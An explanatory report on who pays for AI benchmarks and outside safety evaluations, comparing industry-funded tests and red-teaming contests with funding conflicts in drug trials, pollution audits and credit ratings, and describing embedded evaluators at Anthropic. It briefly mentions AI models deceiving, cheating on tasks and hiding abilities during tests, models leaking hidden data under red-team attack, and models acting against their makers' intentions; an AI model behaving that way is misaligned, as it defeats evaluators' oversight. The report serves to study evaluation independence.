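Most of the doubt about o3's score came from OpenAI's access to FrontierMath's problems and solutions, and the payment mattered mainly because OpenAI used it to buy that access. If OpenAI had paid but received neither the problems nor the solutions, as with Google's blind test, Epoch would have had to run o3 itself, probably under its usual limits. The announced score might then have been nearer 10 per cent than 25, and rivals would have had no reason to complain of an unfair advantage.

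If OpenAI had kept its access but Epoch had disclosed the terms from the start, the score would have been just as hard to verify, but readers would have known to treat it as a company's test of its own model. The mathematicians could also have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI, and some would probably have refused. Because the terms were secret, they didn't get that choice, and correcting the benchmark later can't give it back.

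Payment explains very little of what the audit found at Arena in early 2025, because Arena's paid service did not yet exist. Meta gained from testing many versions privately, and the larger developers gained from seeing more of the voters' requests. A free leaderboard run entirely by academics would have the same problem if it allowed the same private tests.

Publishing all 27 scores would let readers correct for luck, but it would not remove any advantage Meta gained from the data it collected during the tests. That would require limiting private versions or giving companies equal access to the conversations. Disclosing who funded a leaderboard would solve neither problem. A reader interpreting a launch announcement would learn more from "the best of 27 versions" than from the names of Arena's investors.

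## Safety tests and prizes funded by AI companies

Like a poor score on a mathematics test, a poor score on a safety test makes a model harder to sell, but it can also delay the model's release or lead a government to restrict it. AI companies still help pay for outside safety tests, and some have publicly called for more, as Anthropic did in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). A company that pays for a test can decide which dangers the test covers.

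The table compares SafeBench, a foundation-funded prize for new safety benchmarks, with five schemes that AI companies supported. Two of those five were red-teaming contests, in which people try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

| Scheme | Who paid | Amount | Who set the topics | Who judged | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation grants, 2024 | Anthropic | No total announced | Anthropic | Anthropic | Terms not public |
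| AI Safety Fund, from 2023 | Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors | Over $10 million | The fund, with advisers including company experts | The fund's reviewers | Grantees, with limits on dangerous findings |
| DEF CON contest, 2023 | Public and private backers; companies lent models | Prizes worth about $13,500 | Non-profits, companies and the White House | An independent panel | The organisers, after partners had seen the report |
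| OpenAI's Kaggle contest, 2025 | OpenAI | $500,000 | OpenAI | Seven experts, five from AI developers | Entrants |
| AILuminate, from 2024 | Members and sponsors of MLCommons | Not public | An MLCommons working group | Software | MLCommons |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | Schmidt Sciences | $250,000 | The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | A panel the Center chose | Entrants |

Anthropic's programme is the hardest to assess. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* lists its three priorities as "AI safety level" assessments, measures of advanced abilities and safety, and tools for building tests. AI safety levels are grades in Anthropic's policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic needed these tests for its own decisions, so it had a reason to want them accurate, although a high grade would cost it money. Plushcap's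 *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* (2024) also mentions societal impacts as a topic. But Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of its grants, so outsiders can't tell whether any money went to that topic.

### What the AI Safety Fund paid for

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and that October they announced the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists. According to the forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the fund's main purpose was to develop tests for "potentially dangerous capabilities". The announcement gave only a combined total for the companies and philanthropists, so the companies' share is unknown.

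The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. It invited the first grantees to apply and paid only for research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule excluded tests done before a model's release, when a bad result could still stop the launch.

The second round was open to all. In that round's call for biology proposals, *RFP* (2024), the AI Safety Fund offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project and promised that critical views of the funders would not disqualify anyone. This promise protects researchers who find something embarrassing about a company's model, but it doesn't help those who want to study a risk that no call covers.

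Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. A notice from the fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, four concern AI agents, three concern cybersecurity, three appear to concern biology, and one concerns resistance to attack in general. No title mentions bias, privacy, energy use, children or synthetic content such as faked pictures, although the fund had asked for proposals on synthetic content.

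The fund's earlier grants produced two biology benchmarks. One, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The other has about 1,000 prompts about bacterial threats.

### A trial in a real laboratory

High scores on such benchmarks suggest that a chatbot could help a beginner do dangerous work, but testing whether it does requires an experiment with people in a laboratory. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, paid for such an experiment.

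Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen such requests.

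Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent in the two groups. At the low rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is a poor guide to the risk from today's models.

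The Frontier Model Forum promised in *Latest from the FMF* that an "independent advisory board" would review the results before publication. Hong and colleagues disclose that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, which authorised publication. Reviewing such findings for danger is sensible, but this arrangement also gave the Forum, an industry body, a say in whether a result that embarrassed its members was published. There is no sign that it used this power to protect them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI.

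*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more worrying result for tasks done on a computer. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four benchmarks they beat experts who had no AI. One of the researchers, Jasper Götting, had led the paper on the Virology Capabilities Test. People who had worked with the fund's money therefore published alarming findings as well as reassuring ones. That counts against the suspicion that the companies were buying good news, but it doesn't address the complaint about topics, since both experiments concerned biology.

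### Two public contests

The DEF CON contest, held at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, covered far more subjects. Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. Eight developers provided models, and 2,244 people tried to make them fail at 21 challenges.

The organisers based the challenges on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so the challenges covered racial stereotypes, false legal information, surveillance and excuses for human rights abuses. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design, said in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* that the companies, the White House and civil society groups had worked on it in "equal partnership". Companies will evidently lend their models for tests of everyday harms when someone else chooses the harms.

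Contestants also influenced what the event measured. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the most popular task, with 2,350 conversations, was getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. The three tasks about the treatment of demographic groups together drew 1,684, about as many as the single task of getting a model to make arithmetic errors. The judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 entries, or 42 per cent, although the slides give the rate as 45.39 per cent.

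The final report on the DEF CON 31 red team challenge had authors from Cohere and Google, and the corporate partners saw it before publication. According to its summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the published conversations did not identify the vendors. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete products with extra filters, so a ranking would have been unfair. The organisers could still have named the systems and explained these differences. Because they did not, the public learned that chatbots in general had serious weaknesses, but no company had to answer for the weaknesses in its own system.

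For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They object that such events let the public test finished systems but give it no say in how companies build them. They also note that the organisers' data became the basis of a 2024 prize programme for finding flaws.

OpenAI's contest two years later was a company project from the start. It offered ten prizes of $50,000 for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone could download. OpenAI wanted entries on problems such as deception, cheating on tasks, leaking data and hiding abilities during tests. Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI, one for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. The other two came from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception.

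Jen Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, welcomed the contest in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025), but objected that it did not emphasise child abuse material, misinformation or harmful attachments to chatbots. OpenAI had asked for flaws nobody had reported before, which is a reasonable use of a prize, since a company doesn't need 5,000 people to report a problem it already knows about. But a company that pays only for new problems will learn little about whether it has fixed the old ones.

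More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a Munich research centre whose team placed in the top 20 of over 600. OpenAI had promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the findings. The model is free to download, so other researchers can check the entrants' claims and continue testing without OpenAI's permission. But OpenAI's contest for its commercial model that summer was open only to vetted applicants. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered them up to $25,000 for defeating the model's safeguards on ten biology and chemistry questions.

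### AILuminate

AILuminate is an ongoing benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 members (AIwire, 2024) that also runs the MLPerf speed tests. The benchmark sends chatbots thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons, self-harm, hate, privacy and defamation, and software grades the answers. A system rated "Excellent" gives unacceptable answers to fewer than one prompt in 1,000. A system rated "Good" does only about as well as a reference based on small, freely available models.

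This range is much wider than the AI Safety Fund's, although technology companies have a large role in the consortium. The benchmark does not cover bias because, according to MLCommons, it uses single questions and testing for bias requires longer or repeated conversations. This explanation is only partly convincing, because BBQ tests one form of bias with single multiple-choice questions.

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the organization had tested 109 models by 2026. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades in ordinary use, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that every model tested did worse when people attacked its safeguards. MLCommons has so far run the attack tests only on models with downloadable parameters, and it withholds their names because the benchmark is still in development. A hospital choosing a chatbot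 can therefore look up how it behaves in ordinary use, but not how it responds to attempted misuse.

### When a safety score measures ability

A safety test can cover a well-chosen topic and still not be useful. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. If they do, a company can present gains in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

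Ren and colleagues collected dozens of models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one ability score per model. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, that finds the weighted mixture of tests accounting for most of the differences between models. This single score captured roughly three-quarters of the variation. They then compared each model's rank on ability with its rank on a safety test:

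$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Suppose five models rank in the same order on the ability and safety tests, except that the top two swap places. The sum of the squared differences is 2, so ρ is 0.9. Someone who already knew the ability ranking would learn almost nothing from the safety ranking.

| Safety test | What it covers | Link with general ability |
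|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | Strong, about 0.8 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgements | Strong, about 0.8 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests under attack | Weak |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | Reversed: abler models do worse |

One of the failures came from close to home, since Dan Hendrycks, the senior researcher on *Safetywashing*, had led the work on ETHICS.

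The choice of metric could also determine whether a test passed. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives its confidence as 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives 90. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model looks safer only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores followed ability very closely, while a direct measure of calibration error did not.

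A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the cause. The correlation also doesn't explain why the scores rise together, since the companies that build the most capable models may also do the most safety training. The method does show that a rising TruthfulQA score is poor evidence of extra safety work.

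Later results mostly agree with these findings. The attack tests on AILuminate suggest that more capable models are not automatically more resistant to misuse. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlates with reasoning scores, which makes it doubtful that BBQ measures something separate from general ability. Ren and colleagues had found only weak links between bias and ability, but the two studies used different models and measures. The AI Index also reports that training a model to improve on one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made it worse on others, so a higher score on one safety test may come with a loss that the test does not measure.

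### What developers test and what outsiders test

Reuel and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on what evaluations cover in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models (first-party evaluation) and 183 later sources, many from outside evaluators (third-party evaluation). They looked for seven subjects: bias, harmful content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the treatment of workers who label data and moderate content.

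Developers reported little on these subjects, often superficially, and their reporting on bias and environmental cost declined over time. Outside studies covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. Part of this contrast arises because outside studies were sampled for evaluating one of the seven subjects, while launch reports serve many purposes and may not mention bias at all. The decline in developers' own reporting is harder to attribute to this difference, since it compares launch reports with earlier launch reports.

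Outsiders can ask a chatbot thousands of questions about men and women, but they can't measure the electricity used to train it or find out what its developer paid data workers. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that disclosing such information was often a low priority unless customers or regulators wanted it.

### Money, models and expertise

The companies argue that independent safety research was too small for the speed of AI development, and that they had the money, models and expertise to expand it. Their claim about models is the strongest, because Hong and colleagues needed leading models without the usual safety filters, which outsiders can normally get only with a developer's help. The claim about money is weaker, because philanthropists helped pay for the AI Safety Fund and the laboratory trial, and a foundation paid for all of SafeBench. The fund's $10 million is only a tenth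 of the annualised revenue reported for Arena's evaluation service in June 2026. On expertise, Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders did the better work on several social harms.

Critics reply that the topics suit the funders. Testing whether a model could help make a weapon advertises the model's power and concerns a disaster that may never happen, while tests of bias, privacy or working conditions concern harms that people can sue over now. The fund's grants and the decline in developers' reporting on bias both fit this criticism. But the choice of topic is not simply convenient for the funders, because a dangerous result on a weapons test can force a company to delay a product or pay for new safeguards.

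SafeBench, a prize funded by a foundation, provides a rough check on whether company money explains the choice of subjects. Its eight winning benchmarks dealt with hacking, attacks on chatbots and agents, hidden flaws, deception, biology and models' knowledge of themselves. One of them, BioLP-bench, tests whether models can correct mistakes in laboratory instructions. None of the eight was mainly about bias, privacy, energy or labour. The winners covered much the same subjects as the companies' grants, which suggests that the priorities of AI safety researchers matter at least as much as who pays. The comparison is imperfect because Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which also gave money to the AI Safety Fund.

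The coverage data support the critics' description of the gaps better than their explanation for them. The data also weaken the companies' argument based on access. Only developers can report the energy, data and labour that went into a model, yet these are among the subjects they report on least.

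## Whether the payer changes the result in drug trials, pollution audits and credit ratings

No published study appears to have compared AI evaluations that differ only in who paid for them. Researchers have made such comparisons for drug trials, pollution audits and credit ratings, where the party being judged often pays for the judgement.

### Company-funded drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

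Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 in every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 76 in every 100 company-funded ones would. The conclusions of company-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely to favour the product, and they matched the studies' own results less often.

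Reviewers usually judge a trial's quality by checking whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out any planned measurements. Company-funded studies did as well as the others on nearly all of these checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of the treatment. But the checks show only whether a trial fairly tested the question its researchers chose. A company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, run the trial well and still get a favorable result. Reviewers also can't check a trial that nobody published. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained in Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool for assessing bias counted industry sponsorship as a risk.

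The Cochrane evidence is weakest on harms, the subject closest to AI safety testing. Only four papers compared how often sponsored studies and other studies reported favourable results on side effects. Sponsored studies did so an estimated 1.37 times as often, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make such results rarer or almost three times as common.

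The effect also varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found a link with positive results and six did not. A review of 67 trials of supplements in infant formula, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no significant link. However, 32 of its 40 company-funded trials reached positive conclusions (80 per cent), compared with 7 of the 11 with other declared funding (64 per cent). The first rate is about 1.26 times the second, close to Cochrane's ratio, but 11 trials are too few to tell whether the difference arose by chance.

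Company-funded animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, found smaller benefits than other studies did, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials would lose money if the animal results misled it. Yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 company-funded studies, compared with 21 of 28 others.

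### The same two drugs with different sponsors

Companies may pay to test better drugs, which could explain the Cochrane figures without any bias. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

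Some of the comparisons used a placebo. In trials sponsored by the maker of paroxetine, another antidepressant, 47 per cent of patients on the drug improved substantially, against 31 per cent on the placebo. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two gaps:

$$(47 - 31) - (25 - 23) = 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

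Oostrom compared results for identical pairs of drugs across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's advantage over the weakest treatment in the trial was 49 per cent larger when its own manufacturer was involved. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors to test them against. Comparing identical pairs excludes both effects, so the total advantage a company gains from sponsoring trials could be larger.

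Most of the remaining effect seems to come from unpublished trials. Oostrom had data on 77 of these, but many more were missing. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in the data, which suggests there were about four trials for each one with known results. Adding enough unpublished trials to match that ratio removed about 90 per cent of the sponsorship effect. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the missing trials resemble the 77 that Oostrom found. Differences in dose, length and patients explained about 4 per cent of the effect, but the margin of error reaches 45 per cent, so trial design could still matter a lot.

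From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterwards. Registration probably helped, but a 2007 US law on reporting results and changing attitudes to openness may also have contributed.

### The Gujarat experiment

Psychiatric drug trials were not assigned to sponsors at random, so they may differ in other ways. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists randomised the arrangements for choosing and paying auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes their two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator on 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

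Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The economists had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements and found that auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit.

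For about half the plants, chosen at random, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

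The results were clearest for airborne particles. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, because an auditor who wants to please a plant without attracting attention will report a reading just below that limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

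Across all pollutants, the reforms made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and at the worst plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so the others had less reason to clean up. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper's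 estimate for air alone is too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. The economists had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can take the extra money without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will find work even with some checks. Random assignment won't help much if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking readings.

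The bonus started a year later than the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the bonus was not randomly assigned to auditors, and something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise.

The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that the party being judged should not pay. In 2015 the state began assigning auditors at random and adopted repeat checks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Plants now pay a fixed price for their audits, but software chooses the auditor. J-PAL does not report a comparable test of the statewide system. Such a test would help show whether it is enough to stop plants from choosing their auditors.

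### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. John Moody published the first ratings of company bonds in a 1909 book (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt 2023, *The Value of Ratings*). Rating agencies later charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, instead, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

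*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

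S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Jiang and colleagues see this as evidence of a conflict of interest. But *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), which covers the same period, reports that after the switch to issuer payment, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than those paid by investors. Their more optimistic grades also predicted higher profits. This may be because issuers who pay an agency also tell it things that investors don't know.

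Both findings may be right, since an agency could learn more about every issuer and still be somewhat generous to its best customers. The pattern of S&P's rating increases doesn't settle the matter, because private information may have been most useful for the same bonds whose issuers had the most to gain.

Issuers can also shop for better grades by asking several agencies for a provisional rating and publishing only the highest. Suppose three unbiased agencies each make random errors with a standard deviation of one grade. The highest of their three ratings will be about 0.85 grades too high on average. A developer gets the same statistical effect by publishing the best of 27 versions on Arena. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that issuers would pay upfront, so that an agency would not lose its whole fee by giving an unwelcome rating.

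More recent evidence suggests that fees matter too. A research summary from the Review of Finance reports that rating agencies were most optimistic about the type of security that earned them the most at the time. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang showing that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

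Defenders of issuer-pays reply that agencies have to protect their reputations, because if an agency's top-rated bonds keep defaulting, investors will ignore its grades and issuers will have no reason to buy them. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-pays produces better ratings than the alternatives, and points out that even in the 2008–09 crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. This shows that the agencies put the securities in roughly the right order, but the grades could still have been wrong, since rating every security two grades too high would have produced the same order.

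Charging investors doesn't remove the problem either. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors may be able to hold risky bonds, or hold them at lower cost, only if the rating is good enough, so they too can want a generous rating.

### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

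Evidence from these fields suggests that a payer can affect a result by choosing the judge, choosing the question, publishing selectively, or giving the judge hope of repeat business. All four could happen in AI, but some of the remedies would work less well there.

An AI developer that can choose its evaluator can look for a lenient one, as the Gujarat plants did. Assigning evaluators at random would stop this, but it would not give them access to the model. In Gujarat, auditors had a standard list of pollutants to measure, and the regulator could cut off the electricity of a plant that refused an audit. A developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could offer it less time, a different version of the model or fewer technical details. Random assignment would therefore need fixed terms of access. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about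 a client, as AI evaluators probably do.

Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI evaluation. In Gujarat the engineers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large, consistent gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. AI evaluators don't agree on methods in this way, so a gap like the one between OpenAI's and Epoch's FrontierMath scores for o3 need not mean that either was dishonest. An accuracy bonus based on a second test could reward evaluators for using the same software as the checker. Until evaluators agree on more of their methods, a checker could at least rerun the original test exactly, which would catch invented results but not a badly chosen test.

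A sponsor can influence the result by choosing the question, even when the judge is honest, and this can easily happen in AI too. A drug company can compare its drug with a weak competitor, and an AI company can similarly choose a danger on which it expects its model to look safe. Random assignment and a central pool would not prevent this if the developer still wrote the list of topics. The effect may be smaller than critics expect, since the foundation-funded SafeBench prize went to much the same subjects as the companies' grants. But as in drug trials, checks on how well researchers ran a study will miss a bias in what they chose to study.

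Selective publication is probably easier in AI than in medicine. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to figures Oostrom cites, and involves patients and doctors who will know that it took place. A developer can run a safety test on its own computers in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing. This also weakens registration, the remedy that seems to have worked for drugs, because a developer could run a test privately, see a good result, and only then register the test as a plan. Registration would work better for tests that outsiders run on questions the developer has not seen. It would also need someone with the power to enforce it, as medical journals had, because a company can announce its model's scores on its own website without an editor's permission.

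Hope of repeat business may affect AI evaluators more than it affected Gujarat's auditors, because evaluators of the most advanced models have only a handful of possible clients. An auditor who lost one textile factory could look for another among hundreds. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which they need for their research and can't buy elsewhere. Even an evaluator that takes no fee could therefore avoid offending a developer to keep that access, and a central pool that replaced only the fees would not remove that motive.

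Reputation might counteract this if outsiders could tell which evaluators were right. In Gujarat, the engineers usually repeated a reading within a couple of weeks, and investors eventually learn whether a bond defaulted. But an evaluator that wrongly calls an AI model safe may never be proved wrong, because the failure it missed may be rare and the developer may replace the model within months. A strict evaluator would also struggle to prove that its warnings were justified, especially if the developer acted on them and nothing went wrong.

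## Who pays outside safety evaluators now, and how independent they are

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on finished AI models, with whatever access the developer chose to give them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors governments place in large banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month. By late November the two companies had announced work with six outside organisations, on very different terms.

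### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

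Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. In the same announcement, it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

The fee may matter less than the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint group to sell services built on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and that Accenture would become the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a report led banks and hospitals to avoid Claude, Accenture would lose sales as well as Anthropic.

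Accenture has a reason to want accurate results. If Claude misbehaves in a client's systems, Accenture will have to explain why it recommended Claude. But that risk gives it little reason to publish the results, because it could protect itself by learning about a fault privately and asking Anthropic to fix it.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company it judges or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's Claude business could not survive without Anthropic, although Accenture as a whole is large enough to do so.

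### METR inside Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to its internal tools. The fullest account of the terms, the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes the team's access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

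Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from METR, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and the internal design of its models. It withholds the designs on the grounds that a leak could be damaging, since METR also works with Anthropic's rivals, and that the designs seldom matter for judging risk. METR staff outside the team embedded at Anthropic cannot see that team's work.

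Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier see only what Anthropic selects for a narrow question and need its approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, has much wider access but the same publication rights as those in the second.

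Anthropic can't block a METR report, but it has the final say on whether a passage contains information it may remove. METR can tell readers if it thinks a removal was unjustified, but not what the passage said.

METR had already published critical findings under worse terms. On 20 October it released a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which it had agreed to write before the new arrangement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or deleted any part of it but did neither, and METR says its discussions with Anthropic did not change its conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high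 risk.

That review is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic, because a company that wanted only praise would not have welcomed it. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding threatened a product launch, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has had a more limited role. For a trial review that it published in July, it received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of further material. Anthropic also answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic kept the right to veto that review too.

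### Where METR's money comes from

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small amount advising the European Union's AI Office.

In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its funding is still small compared with the $400 million a year, on average, that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest.

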